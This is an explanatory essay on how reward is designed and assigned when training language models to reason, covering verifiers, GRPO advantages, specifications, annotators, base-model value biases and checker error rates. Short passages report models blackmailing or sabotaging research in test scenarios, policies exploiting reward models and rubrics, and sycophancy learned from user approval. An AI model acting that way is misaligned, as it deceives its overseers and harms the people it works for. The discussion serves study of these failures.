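# Reward design for training language models to reason: who sets the reward and how it is divided among the steps

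## How reward trains a language model to reason

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, and after enough of this training it can solve some problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, so developers convey what they want mainly through the reward.

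In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek-AI used a simple reward to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. It rewarded only the right final answer and the required layout, not the quality of the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the average share of problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model also mattered. DeepSeek-AI notes that it had already seen a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, and so could produce plausible solutions for the training to select from.

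### The training loop

Take a small problem. Pens cost £2 for three; what do 12 pens cost with 25% off? It resembles the problems in GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Here there are three steps: 12 pens make 4 groups, 4 groups cost £8 at full price, and a quarter off leaves £6. One round of training goes like this:

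1. The model samples several solutions to the same problem. They differ because each token is a random draw.
2. A scorer gives each solution a reward.
3. A formula turns the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse than expected each solution did.
4. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens of solutions with a negative advantage less probable.

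The adjusted model then generates solutions to other problems, and the process repeats. For R1-Zero, each update used 32 problems with 16 solutions each, and training lasted 10,400 updates.

Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses an action in a given state. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define the state as the problem plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is then appended to the text. Training aims to produce a policy with the highest possible expected reward. The reasoning text that the policy writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*.

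Suppose the policy samples four solutions to the pens problem.

| Solution | Number of groups | Full price | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 | six pounds |

A is correct at every step. B makes a mistake only in the discount step. C multiplies 4 by 2 and gets 6, then leaves out the discount, so its two errors produce the right answer. D has the same reasoning as A but writes the answer in words.

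### Where the score comes from

The *intended reward* is the score the designer would give a solution if he or she could judge it perfectly. Nobody can do that for millions of solutions, so training uses a substitute. One kind of substitute is a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects a response, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or by running tests. For R1-Zero's mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the reference and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A compiler and a set of test cases determined the reward for competition programming problems. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

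The alternative is a *reward model*, a trained model that gives a response, or part of one, a numerical score. A common way to build one starts from comparisons: people see two responses and pick the better, and training fits the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ so that the probability of preferring the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A reward model can score an essay or a proof for which no reference answer exists, but its score is a prediction and can be wrong in ways that a string comparison cannot. The literature does not consistently distinguish "reward model" from "verifier". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that reward models are often called verifiers, and Cobbe and colleagues used "verifiers" for trained models that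 estimated the probability that a solution was correct.

How much text each score covers is a separate choice. An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole solution, usually based on its final answer. Formally, every token earns zero except the last, which earns the whole reward. A *process reward* is a score given at the end of each reasoning step by a *process reward model*, or PRM. Solution B's outcome reward is 0, but its step scores could be 1, 1, 0, which would show where it failed. Labelling steps to train a PRM requires a rule for the steps after a mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labelled every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. Under that rule, solution C gets 1, 0, 0, even though its last number matches the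 reference.

These sources of reward came into use at different times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained policies against a reward model fitted to their choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. In mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues had meanwhile trained a model on final-answer labels and used it to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions. Uesato and colleagues later collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Human experts then labelled each step for the PRM800K dataset, an approach that *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as high-quality but costly and hard to scale. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits Uesato's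 group and a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues with showing that step-trained reward models are more reliable than outcome-trained ones. DeepSeek-R1 then turned the field towards checkable answers. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had observed policies exploiting such models during large-scale training, but it kept learned reward models for general requests such as writing. Since then, much of the work has moved to agents, which use tools over many turns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys research up to July 2026 in which a single judgement of success or failure may cover more than 100,000 tokens.

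### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy nearly always solves a problem, one more right answer is no reason to change anything, whereas a right answer to a problem that it nearly always fails is worth learning from. The comparison needs an expectation. The *value* of a point in a solution is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there, written $V(s)$ for a state $s$. The advantage of an action $a$ is the expected reward after taking it, $Q(s,a)$, minus the value of the state before it:

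$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers for the pens problem, that after finding 4 groups the policy reaches the right answer 70% of the time. If it then writes a full price of £6, it reaches the right answer only 10% of the time. The advantage of writing £6 is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. Writing £6 is therefore a bad step, even though Solution C made this mistake and still reached the right answer.

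Nobody knows the true values, and methods differ mainly in how they estimate them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second model to predict the value at every token. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a comparable amount of memory and computation. Predicting the value is also hard when the only reward arrives at the end. DeepSeek-R1 points out that long chains of thought make it harder, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

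*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. If solution $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

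With an outcome reward, every token of solution $i$ receives this same number. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards, and the finer ways of dividing a reward are a subject of their own.)

The advantage then enters the update. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the policy being adjusted divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The optimizer increases

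$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

averaged over tokens and solutions. With a positive advantage, raising the token's probability helps until $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, after which there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage, lowering it helps until $1-\varepsilon$. The clipping keeps one batch of lucky or unlucky samples from moving the policy too far. Both DeepSeek papers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, though *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops that penalty to encourage exploration.

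GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computation and tuning than PPO. When DeepSeek-AI compared the two algorithms on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting of λ, which controls how PPO combines observed rewards with the value model's predictions. PPO came close to GRPO after tuning, so the comparison does not show that a group average is a better estimate than a learned value.

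### Four solutions, two checkers

With a checker that recognizes only digits, solutions A and C match the reference answer, 6, and get a reward of 1. B gets 0 because its answer is wrong, and D gets 0 because its answer is written as "six pounds". The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages for A through D are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If a slightly better checker also accepts "six pounds", the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

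| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, digits only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reward, words accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of solutions. Dividing by one less, as statisticians do for a sample, shrinks every figure by the same factor, so ±1 becomes ±0.87 and the pattern doesn't change.

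B's own reward is 0 in both cases, but its advantage falls from −1 to −1.73 because it is now the only failure. In general, if a share $p$ of the group earns 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success among 16 attempts gets about +3.9, and the 15 failures get about −0.26 each. Rare results thus have a large effect on training, which is useful when they are real but harmful when the checker has made a mistake. If all the solutions score the same, the standard deviation is zero and there is no difference to learn from. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong solution.

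With the digits-only checker, D gets the same −1 as B, and C gets the same +1 as A. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Requiring answers in digits is reasonable, since a fixed format makes automatic checking more reliable, and under such a rule D did break an instruction. C is a harder case. A designer who cares only about the final answer would give the four solutions rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1. One who wants sound working, for example in a program that teaches children, would give 1, 0, 0, 1, and the advantages would be +1, −1, −1, +1. Someone has to decide what counts before an algorithm can be judged right or wrong, and the choice of who decides matters.

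If the designer wants sound working in any notation, the digits-only checker is wrong to accept C and to reject D. Solutions like C are common enough to matter. Cobbe and colleagues noted that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer and so mislabels their training data. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens using *trace error*, which is the share of problems with a right final answer whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Trace error was 19.8% for a model that started from a few worked examples and then trained on final answers alone, with majority voting used to pick the answer. The estimate is noisy, ranging from 7.9% if both annotators had to see an error to 31.7% if one was enough. When such a solution receives a positive advantage, training makes the model more likely to produce it again.

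Even a perfectly reliable check of the final answer doesn't identify which steps made it right or wrong. B's first two steps are correct but receive −1.73 along with the bad one. Three of the four solutions correctly give the full price as £8, and their advantages of +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58 add up to −0.58. The other gives £6 and has an advantage of +0.58. If the solutions are equally long and the better checker scores them, the update on this group pushes the policy away from the correct full price and towards the wrong one. This should correct itself over many groups, since solutions that write £6 will mostly fail, but more samples are needed to average out the noise. Zhang calls the equal sharing of credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter solutions. A solution to a problem like those in GSM8K takes around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the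 2025 AIME, and every token in a solution gets the same advantage.

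## Deciding what to reward, and who decides

In arithmetic, it hardly matters who sets the reward, provided they can do the sum, because twelve pens at 50p each cost £6 whoever writes the answer key. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI similarly observes that a capable model can often manage without detailed rules in subjects with objective success criteria, such as mathematics. The Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI reports that its newer models learn to do this from reinforcement learning anyway.

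An answer key that contains only the number 6 gives full reward to solution C, which shows its working but reaches the answer by luck. Whoever wrote that key decided, perhaps without noticing, that a lucky answer should earn as much as a sound one. A question about medicine or politics may have no key, so somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like before any answer can be rewarded. Developers, task authors, annotators and experts each make part of that decision. The pretrained model underneath the reward model also influences it, and developers usually pick that model for its performance rather than for the opinions its outputs reflect.

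### Written specifications

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. The document mainly ranks instructions by authority. Outside developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can override a larger set of defaults. Short examples pair a compliant response with a violation. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and asking for an ethical justification first is a violation. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of employees have written passages, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can read the document and object to it, and OpenAI has made many changes after public feedback, but the company decides which objections to accept.

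Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, several Claude models contributed, and the company asked outside experts for comments. Anthropic writes mainly for Claude, while OpenAI writes mainly for people. Anthropic gives reasons more often than rules because it expects a model that understands the reasons to handle new situations better. Both companies publish these documents but don't give outsiders a vote on them.

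A specification must be turned into examples and scores before it can be used to reward a model. OpenAI trains towards the Model Spec and tests against it, but it calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the training recipe for each behaviour. Anthropic describes its process in more detail. Claude uses the constitution to write training documents, conversations and model responses, and to rank possible responses. A reward model can learn from such rankings. The practice grew out of Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which Anthropic replaced all human data on harmlessness with a model's judgements.

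Experiments can partly answer how much the constitution matters at each stage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach a goal. Their training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it. Models trained on the finished data misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% without that step. Most experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, but the team reports similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

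Kutasov and colleagues also filtered another training set, made of scenarios close to the tests. Keeping only the transcripts that a language model had checked for misbehaviour reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the score of Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it trains from comparisons, worked even worse. They think this model was poorly calibrated about proper behaviour in such situations. A company can therefore publish one standard while training with a reward model that scores by another, and readers could not tell from the published document.

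A specification can also change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification before any fine-tuning on behaviour. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents had discussed different specifications, a difference that inspecting the rewards alone would not explain.

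OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't yet match its Spec. It usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, can't cover every situation, and can produce the right output for an unintended reason. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how closely models follow the Spec. An outsider can use such tests to show that a model breaks a published rule, but not to tell whether a bad reward or a gap in the training data caused the failure.

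### Tasks, tests and training environments

Task authors control the reward more directly than specification writers do, because their work is used every time the policy attempts a problem. They choose the question, the reference answer and the tests. For agents, they build a whole *environment*, a simulated setting with files, tools and a final check that determines whether the job is done. Some task authors work for the developer, and others work for outside firms that sell it environments. If a supplier's tests check only a program's output, a clean program and a barely readable one with the same output earn the same reward. The supplier has then chosen to reward only the result, like someone who writes only "6" in an answer key.

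Public documents give much less detail about training environments and their tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their specifications don't name any environment suppliers or reproduce any of the suppliers' tests, and OpenAI notes that the Spec doesn't describe its entire training process. The developer can reject a purchased environment or demand changes, but a user harmed by a badly written test has no practical way to find it. Errors are easier to find in open datasets, since anyone can look up a problem in GSM8K, check the reference answer and report a mistake.

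Task authors also control the reward through the situations they leave out. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for teaching harmlessness were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues saw no sign that training had rewarded blackmail. They concluded that Claude blackmailed in tests where it acted as an agent largely because it had too little practice at behaving well with tools. Adding tool definitions to the old environments and varying their instructions reduced the misbehaviour substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A review of a reward should therefore list the situations that the tasks cover, as well as the scoring rules.

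### Turning comparisons into scores

Where no answer key exists, developers often ask people to compare responses. The formula that turns their choices into scores, which the previous section introduced without its name, is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It can also be written in terms of the gap between the two scores:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first response, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference between the scores matters. People would therefore probably choose a response over those with lower scores, but it isn't necessarily good, since the others may all be poor. GRPO suits these scores because subtracting the group's average removes any constant that the reward model adds to the score of every response to a problem.

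Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing $-\log P$ for each comparison, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose. Suppose the two responses currently score 2 and 1. If the annotator picks the first, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a correction 2.7 times as large. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted probability of each response matches the share of annotators who chose it.

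That share depends on what the developer told the annotators to look at. Suppose 100 people compare solutions A and C, both of which end in 6. Sixty read the working and choose A. The other forty look only at the answer, see no difference and guess, so twenty of them also choose A. A therefore wins 80% of the comparisons, a lead of 1.39 points under the formula. If only twenty people had read the working, A would have won 60% and led by 0.41 points. Adding one sentence to the guidelines ("check each step before you choose") could therefore more than triple A's lead, even with the same solutions and annotators.

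Even guidelines that look strict leave room for judgement. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to find the first major mistake, but the annotators still had to agree on what counts as major. The estimate of trace error therefore varied widely depending on whether one annotator or both had to see a mistake. An annotator who disagrees with a guideline can raise it with the employer or ignore the guideline, but ignoring it adds noise to the data. People outside the company can contest the guidelines only if the company publishes them, preferably with the individual votes.

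Without those votes, the scores also don't show who disagreed with whom. A 73% preference may mean that everyone slightly prefers the first response but sometimes changes their mind, or that 73% of people strongly prefer it and the other 27% strongly object. Bradley–Terry gives the same one-point lead in both cases, and the policy learns the majority's taste. Replacing the annotators with a language model saves money but doesn't solve this problem, and it adds biases. Pan and colleagues mention a tendency to favour the model's own writing and sensitivity to the order of the responses.

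### Turning rubrics into scores

A *rubric* makes some of these choices visible. It lists criteria with a weight for each, and a *judge*, usually a language model prompted or trained to grade responses, decides which criteria a response meets. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

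A rubric for the pens problem might give 5 points for the right price, 3 for applying the discount and 2 for stating the currency. Suppose that A, B and C each put a pound sign before their final number, which the earlier table left out. C gets the points for price and currency but not for the discount, so it scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. With weights of 2, 6 and 2, it scores 0.4. Whoever sets the weights decides how much reward a lucky answer gets, and any positive weight on the price gives C some reward. To give C no reward, the designer needs a condition, such as awarding no points unless the working is sound.

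The wording of the criteria matters as much as their weights. B subtracted a discount but got the amount wrong, so a judge could reasonably mark "applies the discount" either way. The table gives the rewards and GRPO advantages for the four solutions, first with B failing that criterion under both sets of weights, then with B passing it.

| Weights for price, discount, currency | | A | B | C | D |
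|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 (B fails the discount criterion) | Reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| | Advantage | +0.84 | −1.61 | −0.08 | +0.84 |
| 2, 6, 2 (B fails the discount criterion) | Reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Advantage | +0.98 | −1.26 | −0.70 | +0.98 |
| 2, 6, 2 (B passes the discount criterion) | Reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Advantage | +0.82 | 0 | −1.63 | +0.82 |

C's advantage is slightly negative despite its reward of 0.7, because A and D did better. Marking B as passing the discount criterion then makes C the worst solution in the group. On a harder problem, the weights can matter less. If the policy produced one solution like C and three like B, all failing the discount criterion, C's advantage would be +1.73 under either set of weights, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. Lowering the weight on a lucky answer therefore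 discourages it only when the group also contains a better solution.

Experts write some rubrics. Physicians wrote the ones in HealthBench, a set of tests for medical conversations. They can distinguish omissions that would endanger a patient from minor ones, and a judge can use the rubric to apply that knowledge to many responses without consulting them again. Publishing the rubric also lets other physicians dispute a particular line or weight, which is much harder to do with a score from a trained reward model.

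Models now write rubrics too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits they wanted OpenAI's models to have, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The traits came from recurring concerns in AI safety research. A language model received a description of one trait and one of twelve subject areas, then wrote a realistic conversation in which behaving well was difficult. Each conversation came with its own grading criteria. In one, a user drafting a health article can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. The criteria require the assistant to retract the claim clearly, invent no new citations and offer only claims the user can check.

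These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the comparison model received ordinary training data in their place. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the added conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. A list of good traits chosen by a few researchers thus affected behaviour far beyond the conversations that rewarded it. OpenAI's paper includes the full list, so others can dispute it. The experiment doesn't show that these fifteen traits were the best choice, because the researchers didn't train a model on any other list.

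A judge that applies written rules also has to interpret them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers built a reasoning model to rank responses according to the Model Spec, and they acknowledge that different models could rank the same responses differently. For example, the Spec says that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and the judge must decide what "generally" allows. Judge errors and policies that learn to exploit a rubric are separate issues from who wrote the rubric.

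### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and training it further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of starting model affects more than the accuracy of the scores. They used ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma.

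Their method grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers, who asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. One developer had trained two of those models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Scoring a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so for the ten-model comparison the team scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values. They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

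One dictionary sorts words into *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). When asked about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the difference concerns values and not just a preference for certain words. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random draw from the group with the higher average would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time. On average, the Llama models' ten highest-ranked words still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma models' included five communion words and no agency words.

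The ten models differ in more than their starting model. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion, and the developers used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the Bradley–Terry loss, using identical preference data and settings. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score the full vocabulary. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stayed roughly constant. This experiment gives much stronger evidence than the comparison of existing models, because only the starting model differed.

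The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together. The team trained on about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset and on between 13,000 and 106,000 from another, and the choice of dataset made little difference. A reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's reward models showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a training method designed to preserve features of the original model, which may explain the result.

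The difference appears before any preference training. The Llama and Gemma language models assign different probabilities to the same agency and communion words, both as pretrained and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, Llama gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and Gemma to "Love", and the gap was mostly wider between larger models. So the people who selected the pretraining text had some influence on the reward, even though they weren't asked to design it.

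These findings don't imply that a reward model built on Gemma is any worse at checking a sum, such as the price of pens. The experiments used one-word answers to very open questions, and they measured scores, not the behaviour of policies trained against those scores. The findings matter most where a reward model has to choose between acceptable answers to a question about how to live. A designer facing such a choice can test candidate reward models built on different base models with the same value-laden questions, and should look closely at any answers on which they disagree.

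One way to address inherited preferences is to give the reward model a description of the user and ask it to judge accordingly. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *EVALUESTEER*. They combined 18 sets of values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as brief or wordy and warm or cold. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in values, style or both. Four general language models acting as judges and two trained reward models then had to pick the response a given user would prefer, across 165,888 comparisons.

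With the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model chose correctly no more than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That higher accuracy is partly a result of the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The 25-point drop is still informative, because the full profile also contained those statements and the models failed to pick them out.

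Without a profile, all six models leaned towards secular answers, and most preferred longer ones. When one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only their preferred style, the models favoured the style match by an average of about 33 percentage points. Cutting the profile to four statements of each kind didn't remove this tendency. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and several are small, so current judges may well do better. The synthetic users are also more consistent than real people, whose choices don't always match their stated values.

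### Who ought to decide

The case for leaving these choices with the developer is that it has to answer for any harm, can see how the rules interact, and learns about misuse that no individual user would notice. The obvious difficulty is that the developer has its own interests. One of the three goals OpenAI lists at the start of its Model Spec is to maintain its licence to operate. OpenAI also promises there to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but outsiders can't check the reward against that promise. A company could even publish one specification and train the models it keeps for internal use on another.

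Domain experts have the strongest claim to decide what to reward when lay people wouldn't recognize the consequences of a mistake. A physician knows that failing to ask about other medicines can matter more than writing a clumsy sentence. Expertise is less decisive in disputes about priorities. Two competent doctors can agree on every fact about a treatment and still disagree about how firmly to recommend it to a reluctant patient. The developer also influences the answer by choosing the experts.

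OpenAI has argued that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it tried to let the public contribute through its collective alignment project. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own rubric items. Their views agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that ranked responses by the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes based on some of these disagreements, adopted several, and postponed or rejected others. Anthropic had earlier taken a principle about respect for disability rights from a research project called Collective Constitutional AI and added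 it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Public input makes the result more legitimate because the people who live with a rule have had some part in making it, though in this case the part was small. OpenAI chose the prompts, had employees and a model turn the rankings into rules, and made the final decision in an internal review. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposed rules were what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and has published the dataset, so others can derive their own rules from the same rankings. Participants also judged the differences between responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A person may approve of a persuasive political essay but oppose a system that could write a million of them. This problem is harder, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it.

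Users know best what they want from a particular conversation, and letting them decide avoids forcing one standard on people who disagree. The Model Spec already treats tone, length and level of detail as defaults that a user can change. Going further would require collecting detailed user profiles, which creates privacy risks, and the EVALUESTEER results suggest that reward models would often apply those profiles incorrectly. A user's approval is also an unreliable guide to the user's interests, let alone anyone else's. People like to hear that they are right, so a policy rewarded for pleasing them will learn to agree with them.

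These claims conflict less when each applies to a particular decision. In a tutoring program built around the pens problem, a competent adult can supply the answer key. Teachers should decide whether solution C earns anything, because they know what a child learns from praise for a lucky answer. Pupils can choose whether explanations are long or short. The developer should set the limits that protect everyone and publish the rubric with its weights, so that a teacher who thinks 0.7 is too much for C can see the number and object.

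## Checking final answers and measuring the checker's errors

Even if the designer decides that solution D deserves full reward, a program has to recognize "six pounds" as 6, and many programs that compare answers would not. A verifier makes a *false positive* error when it accepts a wrong response and a *false negative* error when it rejects a right one. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right responses it rejects.

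Both rates depend on what the designer means by "right", since solution C counts as right only if the working doesn't matter.

### What each kind of checker gets wrong

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its family. Each family still has a typical weakness.

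When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematics answers from a strong open model. Their *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 99%. Their *recall*, the share of right answers they accepted, averaged between 86% and 93%. The checker with the lowest recall mostly compares strings, while the other two can parse mathematical notation. In a typical failure, a checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4 radians. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

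High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. If 90% of the responses are right and a checker accepts 90% of those, it can also accept 8% of the wrong ones and still have a precision of 99%. The same checker would have much lower precision on a policy whose responses are usually wrong.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of program. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and gave them to four configurations of common checkers. The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the configurations. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle, and these failures would be easy to fix.

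Unit tests tend to err in the other direction and accept wrong programs, because a few inputs can't cover everything a program might do. Expanding the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80 lowered measured pass rates by as much as 19% to 29%. Rajan used an automated attacker to look for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and it found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is a share of tasks rather than of wrong patches, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Adding tests can also lead to correct programs being rejected. Of the repair tests that a language model wrote for the same audit, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch.

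Even formal proof checkers, which seem the safest, can reward a wrong answer if the problem is translated badly. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has a small core program that verifies each step. That program certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to translate the problem into that statement. A careless translation of the pens problem might assume both that three pens cost £2 and that one pen costs £1. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a valid proof that the order costs £600. An audit of five Lean benchmarks recorded 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements, which produce false positives, and unprovable statements, for which no solution can earn a reward.

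A language model that compares a response with the reference can recognize 45° as π/4, but it often accepts wrong responses. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM was an exception in one calibration test, where it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The most troubling false positives are responses that contain no solution, such as a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

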